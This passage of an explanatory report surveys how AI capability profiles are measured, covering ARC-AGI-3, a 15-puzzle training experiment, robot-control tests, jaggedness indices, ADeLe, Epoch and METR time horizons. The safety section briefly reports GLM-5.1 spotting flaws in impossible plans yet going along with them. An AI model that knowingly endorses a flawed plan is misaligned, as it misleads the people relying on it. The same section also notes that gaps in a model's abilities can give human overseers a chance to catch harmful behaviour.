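Training data can also bias the answer. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) found that many models tended to answer "10:10" whatever time the clock showed. Advertisements usually set clocks to 10:10 because it looks attractive, so models have probably seen many pictures of clocks showing that time.

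### ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation designed its ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. The first two versions use coloured grids. A puzzle might show three grids, each with a closed green outline, next to copies with the outline filled in yellow. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid.

ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and consists of 135 small games without instructions. Players have to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and reach it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes notes that the model wrote while playing a game labelled s5i5, which has coloured mechanisms that change length. GPT-6 Astra recorded that the control at screen position (39, 4) shortened the mechanism with colour 9, the one at (59, 11) lengthened colour 14, and the one at (49, 18) rotated a part. It also kept track of the current lengths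 and directions. This information let it plan moves in the right order, such as extending colour 8 to length 3, retracting colour 10 to length 2 and then shortening colour 8 to length 1.

About 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, had played the games before the launch. ARC Prize's human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more trial and error than people, even when it succeeded.

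The change took only months. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, a personal note written after the spring releases, reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. The later scores in the table come from ARC Prize's leaderboard.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
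| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 21 September | Grok 4.7 | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.05% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

Part of the jump in September comes from the way ARC Prize connected the model to the games. In the standard set-up, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and it scored 62.7%. When it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%. Earlier models presumably took the test in the standard way, so 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with their scores, and it is still about twice the July record. People had no scratch pad in these tests, but they could remember their reasoning between moves.

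The leading models have closed the gap on all three versions, but it remains wide for some others. Inkling 2 Small, for example, solved 81.7% of the harder grid puzzles but scored only 2.55% on the games, so its skill at inferring a rule from examples did not transfer to discovering one by experiment.

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and does not regard a perfect score on its games as proof of it. The games have fixed, predictable rules and definite goals, so a player who has worked out the rules faces a structured task. Developers had also known the format since March and could have trained their models on similar games. The result shows that the best models can quickly learn unfamiliar rules in a tidy setting, which many researchers had doubted. It does not show that they could do the same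 in a less orderly setting, such as a stranger's kitchen.

### A model that fails the easiest puzzles

Outsiders seldom know what data a commercial model was trained on, which makes its failures hard to explain. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, avoided this problem by training a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle. In this puzzle, the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four frame with one empty square until the tiles are in order.

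Bhatia wrote each puzzle as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols: the 15 tiles, the empty square and a full stop. The first 16 symbols describe the starting board. Each later symbol is the next tile to move, and the full stop means the puzzle is solved. A "teacher" program solved a million random boards, and the model learned to predict the next symbol in these solutions.

The trained model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new random boards (99.9%), and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the moves the teacher would have played. It could not have memorized the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards.

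Then Bhatia gave the model a board one move from the solution. It made a few moves and lost by trying to move a stuck tile. On a board that was already solved, it should have written a full stop, but it again made a few moves and lost. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

Random boards are nearly always well scrambled. Only about one in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so there is roughly a 72% chance that a million random boards include none. Every training solution did pass through a board one move from the end, just before the full stop, but the model had always reached that board after a long series of moves. It had almost never been given such a board in the first 16 symbols, as the starting position. The model could therefore make the last move at the end of a long solution but failed when the puzzle started from the same board.

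A person who can solve hard versions of this puzzle can solve easy ones, because people usually learn the easy ones first. But this model's nearly perfect score on hard boards was no evidence that it could solve easy ones. Testing it on additional random boards would not have revealed this weakness, because they would have been well scrambled too. Average scores likewise hid the weakness of the weather model trained without strong cyclones.

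The experiment proves that a network can learn a skill in this lopsided way and identifies the cause. It can't show that large models fail for the same reason, because their training includes easy and hard versions of many tasks, and they can often write a program to solve a puzzle. Adding easy boards to Bhatia's training data would probably fix this failure, but someone would first have to think of testing the network on easy boards.

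### Steering a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested transfer in a much messier setting. The models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten household and light industrial tasks, and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

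GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Every model steered the robot to its destination in every navigation episode. But the models together got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none of them put any laundry into the washing machine.

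A program can score all ten tasks, so having checkable answers doesn't explain these differences. A model can work out part of the piano and abacus tasks in symbols, and the movement is then a press or a push. Cloth changes shape when a hand grips it, and no short set of rules describes how. But walking through a room and fitting a part are also physical tasks, so the results don't divide neatly into thinking and moving.

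A fair human baseline would be a person steering the same simulated robot through the same camera, since someone loading a real dishwasher can use their own hands. Models' results also depend heavily on the controls. Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller.

The gap in household work remained at the end of November 2026, but it was closing quickly. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) tracks five sets of robot tasks and counts the tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. Their share rose from 17% to 25% over a year, then to 43% in the next three months. General-purpose models now hold the top two places in its ranking, ahead of systems designed for robots.

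### Does AI reason in an alien way?

Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike human thought. She argues that researchers lack adequate ways to measure it and should adapt the methods psychologists use with babies and animals. These subjects cannot explain how they reached an answer, and adults easily read too much into what they do. If models reach right answers in unfamiliar ways, that would help explain why skill at one task predicts skill at others less well in AI than in people.

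The car-wash experiments give her some support, since only changing the distance revealed that a model with the right answer had relied on the wrong factors. *Cognitive Dark Matter* adds that in late 2025 leading models could write a working chess program with movable pieces, but often filled an app for practising checkmates with impossible positions. A novice programmer might have struggled with the code, but would have checked that the app served its purpose.

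*Cognitive Dark Matter* also compares how success rates fall for models and people as tasks get longer. If a system had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute, the tasks it completed 80% of the time would be about 0.32 times as long as those it completed half the time. This ratio is about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. A lower ratio means that success declines more gradually on long tasks, perhaps because people notice and correct their mistakes. But a mixed group of skilled and unskilled people would also have a low ratio, even if nobody corrected anything, because those who hadn't failed in the first hour would mostly be the skilled ones.

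One reply to Mitchell is that the gaps between AI systems and people keep closing. This has happened on ARC-AGI-3, and also on Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, where Gemini 4 Carbon matches people at drawing floor plans from photographs of apartments. It scores 0.586 on a scale where random plans get 0 and perfect ones get 1. These results are good evidence against treating a current failure as a permanent limit, but they answer Mitchell less well, because a system can match people's scores without working as they do. GPT-6 Astra, for example, beat the human baseline at ARC-AGI-3 partly by inventing its own algebraic shorthand.

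New tests also keep revealing new weaknesses. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (October 2026) presented questions about what people see at a glance in a picture. One shows a long library shelf and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered no on each of three attempts. A model that had mastered ARC-AGI-3 a month earlier could still miss something visible in a photograph, though selected examples like this one don't show how often the models fail.

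People fail trick questions too, and 28.5% of those in the car-wash test chose to walk. They answered by pressing one of two buttons and had little reason to think hard, so many of their mistakes may have been careless. A better comparison would vary the distance for people too. If more of them chose to walk when the car wash was nearer, the models' pattern would seem much less strange.

Some failures also come from perception, most clearly in clock reading, or from the prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car-wash question with a short instruction to reason in a fixed series of steps, and the model answered correctly in all 20 trials. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts, the model answered correctly in six of 20 trials with one and in none with the other. The model clearly had the necessary knowledge, but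 whether it used that knowledge depended on the surrounding text.

Better prompts do not always fix the problem, though. Li and colleagues found one that raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by nine points on their broader set of questions but did not improve its selectivity on the pairs, apparently because it made the model more cautious in general. Only one of their twelve combinations of prompt and model brought a real improvement.

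Mitchell has good grounds for saying that success at one task is a poorer guide to a model's other abilities than to a person's. These tests cannot support the further claim that models reason by alien mechanisms, because they measure answers and not the process that produces them. A distracted person and a language model may give the same wrong answer for similar or different reasons.

### What one striking failure can prove

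Bhatia's model failed on a 15 puzzle board that was one move from solved. This one failure is enough to show that the model has no general method for the puzzle, because any such method would work on that board. The model always plays the move it assigns the highest probability, so it will fail on that board every time.

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of what they can do. Kimi K2.5 passed Wunderlich's first trial, then got only five of the next ten right. Even ten correct answers out of ten leave room for doubt, because a model that is right only 74% of the time would get all ten right in about one of every 20 sets.

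Failures that spread online are also a biased sample. If a million people each ask a chatbot one easy question and it is right 99.9% of the time, about a thousand people will get a wrong answer they can post, and hardly anyone will share the 999,000 correct ones. A widely shared screenshot can prove that a mistake is possible, but not how often it happens.

A single failure is also not enough to identify its cause. A model that misreads a clock may have confused the hands, misjudged an angle or defaulted to 10:10, and each problem would need a different fix. Identifying the cause takes further questions that change one thing at a time. The car-wash post was valuable because it led researchers to write such questions. Li and colleagues turned it into 100 matched pairs, and *BrainBench* (2026) made unstated physical requirements a category of its test.

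## How a capability profile is measured

A capability profile compares a system's results across different tasks, which requires a common unit. A mathematics score of 13 out of 15 and a puzzle score of 41% don't have one, so the numbers alone don't show which result is better. Researchers have tried several units, including distance from the human average, the difficulty of the questions a system can handle, and marks for each of ten abilities. The choice of unit affects which high and low points appear in the profile, and some methods can't show a very high point.

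### Distance from the human average

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, measure each score in human standard deviations. (The standard deviation describes how widely people's scores spread around their average.) For task i, the value is

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where x_i is the model's score, μ_i is the human average and σ_i is the human standard deviation. They then clip extreme values. With a limit of 3, anything above 3 becomes 3 and anything below −3 becomes −3. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped values across all N tasks:

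J = √[(1/N) × Σ(z_i − z̄)²]

where z̄ is their average. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a system that is equally bad at everything counts as perfectly smooth.

Morris and colleagues illustrate the method with two Google models and two tests, the AIME mathematics contest and the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
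|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 | (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | (14.25 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.29 | (75 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, the index is half the gap between their scores. The newer model improved at both but much more at the puzzles, so its profile became smoother. The tests also have ceilings, which limit how far apart the scores can be. A perfect score is worth 2.50 in mathematics and 1.57 on the puzzles, so a system with perfect scores on both would still have an index of 0.47.

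A more serious problem is that clipping hides extreme numerical strength, which is where machines have been furthest ahead of people for longest. Suppose a system is 10 standard deviations above people at arithmetic and exactly average at something else. Its index is 5 without clipping but 1.5 with it, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A system with values of 10 and 4 would have both clipped to 3, giving an index of zero. Clipping does stop one extreme result from dominating the index, so publishing the unclipped values next to it would help. But some tasks have no usable value. If nobody can do a task, everyone scores zero, so the standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero.

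Measuring scores in human standard deviations also magnifies small differences on tasks that nearly everyone can do. If people average 99% on some everyday questions with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a model that gets 93% is six standard deviations below them. In the mathematics example, a lead of 46 percentage points is only two standard deviations. This low point in the profile is real in that hardly any person would do so badly, but a user would see only about one extra mistake in 17 questions.

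It is also hard to say what counts as a large index, because zero describes the average of a population and almost no individual would score exactly zero. If people's scores on the two tests followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, individuals' indexes would average about 0.4. Roughly one person in 15 would be at least as uneven as Gemini 3 Pro, and one in 380 at least as uneven as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Morris and colleagues don't compare models with individuals in this way, but doing so would show whether a model's profile is unlike a person's or only unlike the average of many people.

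*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a simpler unit, the percentage of a human sample that a system outperforms on each of ten cognitive faculties. The human scores don't have to follow a bell curve or have a standard deviation above zero. But a system gets 100% whether it beats the best person in the sample narrowly or a thousandfold, so this unit also hides extreme strength.

### ADeLe's scales of difficulty

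A system's ability can also be expressed as the difficulty of the questions it can answer. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe, a method that rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For example, the classic question of where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

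Zhou and colleagues wrote a description and examples for every level, and GPT-4o used them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the ratings five people had agreed on.

To measure one ability, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, then find the level at which the model would get half the questions right. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, this level was 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, and the model's accuracy on the same questions was 62%. If the test had repeated its hardest questions 500 times, the model's accuracy would have dropped below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3. Two accuracy scores can therefore differ because one test has more hard questions, even if the model is equally good at both subjects.

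A test can also become harder without requiring more skill. A model that gets each simple addition right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time. If a benchmark marks all ten as one question, the lower score can look like weak arithmetic. ADeLe's scale for how long a question takes helps separate the effect of length from a lack of arithmetic skill.

Zhou and colleagues profiled 15 models. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason in writing before answering were clearly better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested that last ability. Many benchmarks also measured something other than their stated target. For instance, a civil service exam used to test logical reasoning also depended considerably on most of the other abilities.

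*Nature* published the work on 1 April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) says it resolves the debate over whether AI can reason. Microsoft's *ADeLe* explains that the same model can score more than 90% on an easy "reasoning" test and less than 15% on a demanding one. This explains why people who used different tests disagreed, but not why people disagree about whether a model that gets the right answer has really reasoned.

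A good profile should also predict results on new questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to predict from a question's ratings whether a given model would answer it correctly. They measured how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, where guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to make the same predictions from the questions' text also scored 0.84 on familiar benchmarks, but 0.79 on new tasks. The ratings therefore remain useful on new material, although the predictions are least accurate on new benchmarks, where people need them most.

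Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate for models such as GPT-4o. The 2025 version of the paper gives GPT-4o a score of 0.88 on the ranking measure for familiar benchmarks, so the 88% may not be the share of correct predictions. GPT-4o got 71% of the questions right, so a program that always predicted success would be 71% accurate.

### Ten domains and one total

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each of ten domains is worth 10 points.

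| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories. These results are from October 2025, and at least one is probably out of date. GPT-5 also scored zero for inferring unstated rules from feedback, but a year later GPT-6 did this very well in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

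Full marks mean only that a system has reached the level of a highly proficient adult. A model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would get the same 10 points for mathematics as GPT-5, so the profile is useful for finding weaknesses but is a poor measure of how far AI is ahead of people.

The total also depends on how the researchers divide cognition into domains. Three of the ten domains concern memory, where GPT-5 does badly. Merging them into one and giving the resulting eight domains equal weight would raise its total from 57% to about 65%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable, and they recommend publishing the whole profile.

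Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", in which a system uses one strength to cover for a weakness. A model that can't form lasting memories may reread a long record of earlier conversations each time it is used, and one that misremembers facts may search the web. They argue that these workarounds create an illusion of general ability, and that rereading becomes impractical for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people also keep diaries and look things up. A workaround that always succeeds makes little difference to a user, so the warning is most relevant when a task becomes too demanding for the workaround.

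### Profiles for workplace tasks

The August 2026 report *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* adapts ADeLe's method to choosing work for AI. Two language models rated 19,535 benchmark questions on 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities because their ratings differed too much, and merged the other 16 into eight because questions often required several of them together. They then estimated profiles for six AI systems from Google and OpenAI.

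For each ability that a question requires, the researchers' statistical model subtracts the demand from the system's capability. It then combines these margins into one chance of success. Suppose a system exceeds one demand by 3 and falls short of another by 3. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, the margins cancel out and the chance of success is 50%. If only the lowest margin counts, the chance is about 5%. The researchers chose a rule in between, which gives about 9%, because it best recovered the known profiles of simulated systems. But those simulations followed the same rule, so they can't show whether the rule fits real tasks.

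| Ability | Correct answers on questions that require it | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for facts | 59.0% | 5.59 |
| Social cognition | 65.2% | 4.08 |
| Language | 58.8% | 4.02 |
| Integrating and controlling information | 58.8% | 3.70 |
| Memory for events | 56.0% | 3.23 |
| Planning and simulating actions | 57.3% | 1.99 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 56.8% | 1.22 |
| Object permanence | 45.8% | 0.29 |

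(The figures are averages over the six systems.)

The estimated capabilities vary far more than the raw scores. More than 90% of the questions required both memory for facts and instrumental reasoning, which includes reasoning about causes and about what objects can be used for. When a system failed one of these questions, the statistical model had to estimate which ability was responsible. It couldn't fully separate the three weakest abilities from others, so their exact values are less certain. No question placed a demand of 5 on any ability, so the estimate of 5.59 for factual memory is outside the tested range. The order of the abilities is therefore more believable than the distances between them.

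All six systems had similarly shaped profiles, even though they came from two companies. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly for planning and simulating actions, where it scored 4.25 and the next system scored 2.37. None of the eight abilities is numerical, so these profiles can't show whether AI is particularly good with numbers.

The researchers also asked 410 employees which abilities their work required. Planning, language and several kinds of memory mattered in nearly every activity. Combining these answers with the AI profiles produces suitability scores, which rank systems for an activity but don't give their chances of success. The tests used only text, and the models had no tools, so the scores may underrate complete products. For example, a background program that tracks objects can make up for a model's poor object permanence.

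### Single scales and the general factor

The Epoch Capabilities Index summarizes a general-purpose model in one number. It uses a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which places models and benchmarks on the same scale. The expected score of a model with capability c on a benchmark of difficulty d follows an S-shaped curve:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

where a sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If c equals d, the expected score is 50%. The method estimates all these values together from a large table of results, so it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it requires results on at least four benchmarks.

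The overall index is useful for tracking progress over years when individual benchmarks become too easy. But it doesn't show a model's capability profile, and a highly specialized model may score low despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall index of 160. These indices compare models with each other, so they can't show whether AI in general is better at mathematics than at something else.

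It is also unclear whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI considers a rise from 100 to 110 to be, in theory, as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the size of each step depends on the assumptions of the statistical model, as it does with IQ. The objection is sound, but it mainly affects claims about how much progress has sped up and has less effect on the ranking of AI models.

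The main argument for a single scale is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs within the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the weighted sum of benchmark scores that best captures the variation between models accounts for about half of it, and that every benchmark has a positive weight in that sum. Psychologists found a similar pattern in human test scores and called it the general factor.

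A second, much weaker pattern distinguished models that were good at operating software but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that showed it most strongly were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". It was only borderline significant, but it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding and on models that carry out tasks.

The general factor may exist because models have one underlying ability that improves everything, or because developers work on many unrelated abilities at once to give customers all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, so the controlled training experiments are more informative. They suggest a mixture of the two, since training on mathematics sometimes improved programming and chat but sometimes made other abilities worse.

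Scores on two tests can also correlate simply because models improve over time. Suppose average scores on both tests rise by ten points a year for five years. Within each year, scores on each test have a standard deviation of five points, and scores on the two tests are uncorrelated. Over all five years, the correlation would still be 0.89, because later models tend to beat earlier ones on both tests. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates its correlations.

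Scores on two tasks can correlate perfectly across models while each model's profile remains uneven. Imagine three models that are 2, 4 and 6 standard deviations above people in mathematics, and 3, 2 and 1 below them in reading clocks. The models that are better at mathematics are also better at reading clocks, and the correlation is exactly 1. Yet all three are far above people at mathematics and below them at reading clocks. A general factor among models describes how they differ from one another, not how they compare with people.

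The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab ran into this problem in 2026 when it tried to place groups of people on the Rosetta Stone scale. With all 38 benchmarks included, average people scored above experts. The average people had mostly taken common-sense tests, which the method rates as difficult because they are difficult for AI, while the experts had mostly taken hard science tests. After the lab removed eight benchmarks, the order made sense, with average people at 0.55, experts at 2.54 and top performers at 4.53. The lab suspects that missing data caused much of the misranking, since no average people had taken the hardest tests. But a scale that works only without the common-sense tests can't show how uneven AI's abilities are compared with people's.

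### Choosing the tasks, the people and the tools

Anyone who draws a capability profile must first decide what to include. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of list: cognitive abilities, practical skills and the tasks people use AI for. Psychologists' lists have ten to twenty broad abilities, while a European catalogue has about 14,000 skills. A short list can hide important gaps, a long one is hard to read, and a list based on actual use changes as AI changes.

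Adding similar tests can change the jaggedness index as much as switching to a new model does. If Gemini 2.5 Pro took eight more mathematics tests and did equally well on each, its index would fall from 1.50 to 0.90. That is almost exactly Gemini 3 Pro's index on the original two tests, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro would be no better at the puzzles.

A list can also build in an assumption about what is difficult. The OECD asked experts to describe five levels of AI capability in each of nine domains. In problem solving, the first level covers fully specified problems, and the fifth covers unstructured problems in social settings. Planning programs that are superhuman at logistics therefore reach only level 2. The scale identifies the kind of problem AI struggles with, but it can't provide independent evidence that lack of structure makes problems hard for AI, because it already ranks unstructured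 problems as harder.

The profile depends just as much on which people form the human baseline. The average of 64.2% on ARC-AGI-1 came from one sample of people, while another sample, listed by the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, averaged 77%. With the second average and the same standard deviation, Gemini 3 Pro moves from slightly above the human average to slightly below it, and its jaggedness index rises from 0.91 to 1.19. Experts' scores also vary. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one group of specialists scored 81.2% and another 69.7%, so a model that scores 75% could be above or below "expert level" depending on the group. The mathematics baseline in the Gemini example also comes from a selected group, so comparing both scores with those of ordinary adults would make the profile look more uneven.

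Researchers also have to decide which tools to allow. Testing a model and a person without tools best shows what each can do alone. Allowing tools on both sides better reflects everyday performance, but the result also depends on how good the tools are. Allowing them on only one side answers a narrower question. On FrontierMath, teams of strong mathematics students and experts collectively solved 35% of the problems they were given, with internet access and four and a half hours. That result doesn't show what one mathematician could do alone, or what the same teams could do in a month.

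### Is unevenness only a difference from people?

Morris and colleagues define jaggedness as a difference from the human pattern, and they accept that this is "inherently anthropocentric". If the average language model were the baseline instead, a person would score relatively low on arithmetic and recalling facts, and relatively high on loading a dishwasher.

Replies to *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI* include the example of a chimpanzee, which would probably beat most people at choosing a safe route through the treetops and so is hard to rank simply below them. The post describes Gemini 2.5 Pro writing 401 words when asked for exactly 269. One reply points out that the model processes tokens rather than words, and compares the task to asking a person to talk until they have said 269 words beginning with T. Another reader reported that a newer model completed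 the original task.

The jaggedness index is useful even though a high value doesn't show that something is wrong with a system. People rely on patterns of human ability when they decide whom to trust with a job, and a system with an unfamiliar profile will break those expectations. Comparing the system with people helps to predict where that will happen.

ADeLe does not fully avoid the problem, because although it estimates a model's abilities without any human scores, people wrote its difficulty levels. The researchers behind the workplace profiles say they were guided by roughly how many adults could meet each level, and that a 4 on one scale isn't necessarily as difficult as a 4 on another. The shape of a profile therefore depends partly on where people drew the levels. The demands also may not apply to AI. Programming takes a person a lot of planning, while a model may do the same job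 largely by recognizing patterns.

### Why averages can mislead a safety assessment

Suppose two systems are measured on ten abilities. The first is three standard deviations above the human average at finding flaws in software and one below it at the other nine. The second is one standard deviation above the human average at nine abilities and three below it at noticing when an instruction rests on a false assumption.

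| | High or low point | Other nine abilities | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | +3 | −1 | −0.6 | 1.2 |
| Second system | −3 | +1 | +0.6 | 1.2 |

The first system could be dangerous even though its low average makes it look harmless, because a criminal who can supply the other skills needs only its one strength. A company could decide to let the second system work unsupervised because of its high average, and its one weakness could then cause a serious accident. The jaggedness index is the same for both systems, so it can't be used to distinguish these dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues give a similar warning about a system with a total score of 90% and no ability to store memories.

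A system may become more dangerous as its index falls. Morris and colleagues argue that a very uneven system may depend on people to fill its gaps, which gives them a chance to notice and stop harmful behaviour. Complex attacks usually require several skills, so a system may be able to do more of the work alone if its weakest abilities improve. Gemini 3 Pro's smoother profile came from a large improvement in the weaker of its two abilities. The danger depends on which abilities improved and whether the harmful task needs them.

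A safety assessment therefore needs the separate scores, especially for abilities that could cause harm and for those that could prevent it. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index partly meets this need, since it uses many tests that are not in the general index. Even a complete profile describes only what a system can do, and a system may not use an ability when it matters. In the tests of impossible plans, GLM-5.1 often identified the problem but went along with the plan. A profile that recorded only whether the model could spot the problem would have counted those answers as successes.

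## Whether strength on structured tasks carries over to real work

In the 2023 paper that introduced the "jagged technological frontier", Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. Some did 18 tasks for an imaginary shoe company, such as proposing new products and writing marketing copy. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got much higher marks for quality.

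The other consultants did a task the researchers had designed to be too hard for GPT-4. They had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews inside the company. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it.

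Newer models might well solve that case, and one hard task couldn't show how common such cases were, even in 2023. But the experiment showed that trained professionals could do worse with AI on a task that looked much like the ones where it helped. Gans treats this as a problem of users not knowing where a tool is reliable. In his bridge analogy, short spans are safe and long ones are dangerous, and someone who can't tell them apart may do best to stay off the bridge altogether. A user who knows which spans are short will cross only those, so the same tool is worth more to someone who knows its flaws.

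### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has models attempt the same tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. The curve can be written as

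chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time people take and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. With a horizon of eight hours and β = 1, a model would complete 80% of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour tasks. These are human hours, and the model itself may finish much sooner.

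*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results as of 20 November. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models have since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

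The trend is more certain than the number of hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of how long tasks take people were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour figure would then become as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

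A tenfold increase in the time a task takes people also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Difficulty therefore rose much less between three-minute and 30-minute tasks than between 30-minute and five-hour tasks.

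### Why the longest horizons come from checkable tasks

Long tasks are expensive even before a model attempts them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost more than a million dollars. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), its original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so they were too short to measure the newest models well.

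Marking also takes time. If each of Fithian's 26 systems attempted each of the 228 tasks once, they would produce 5,928 results. An expert who spent an hour marking each would need about three years of full-time work, and estimating a success rate takes more than one attempt. A program can mark all the results quickly if the tasks have checkable answers.

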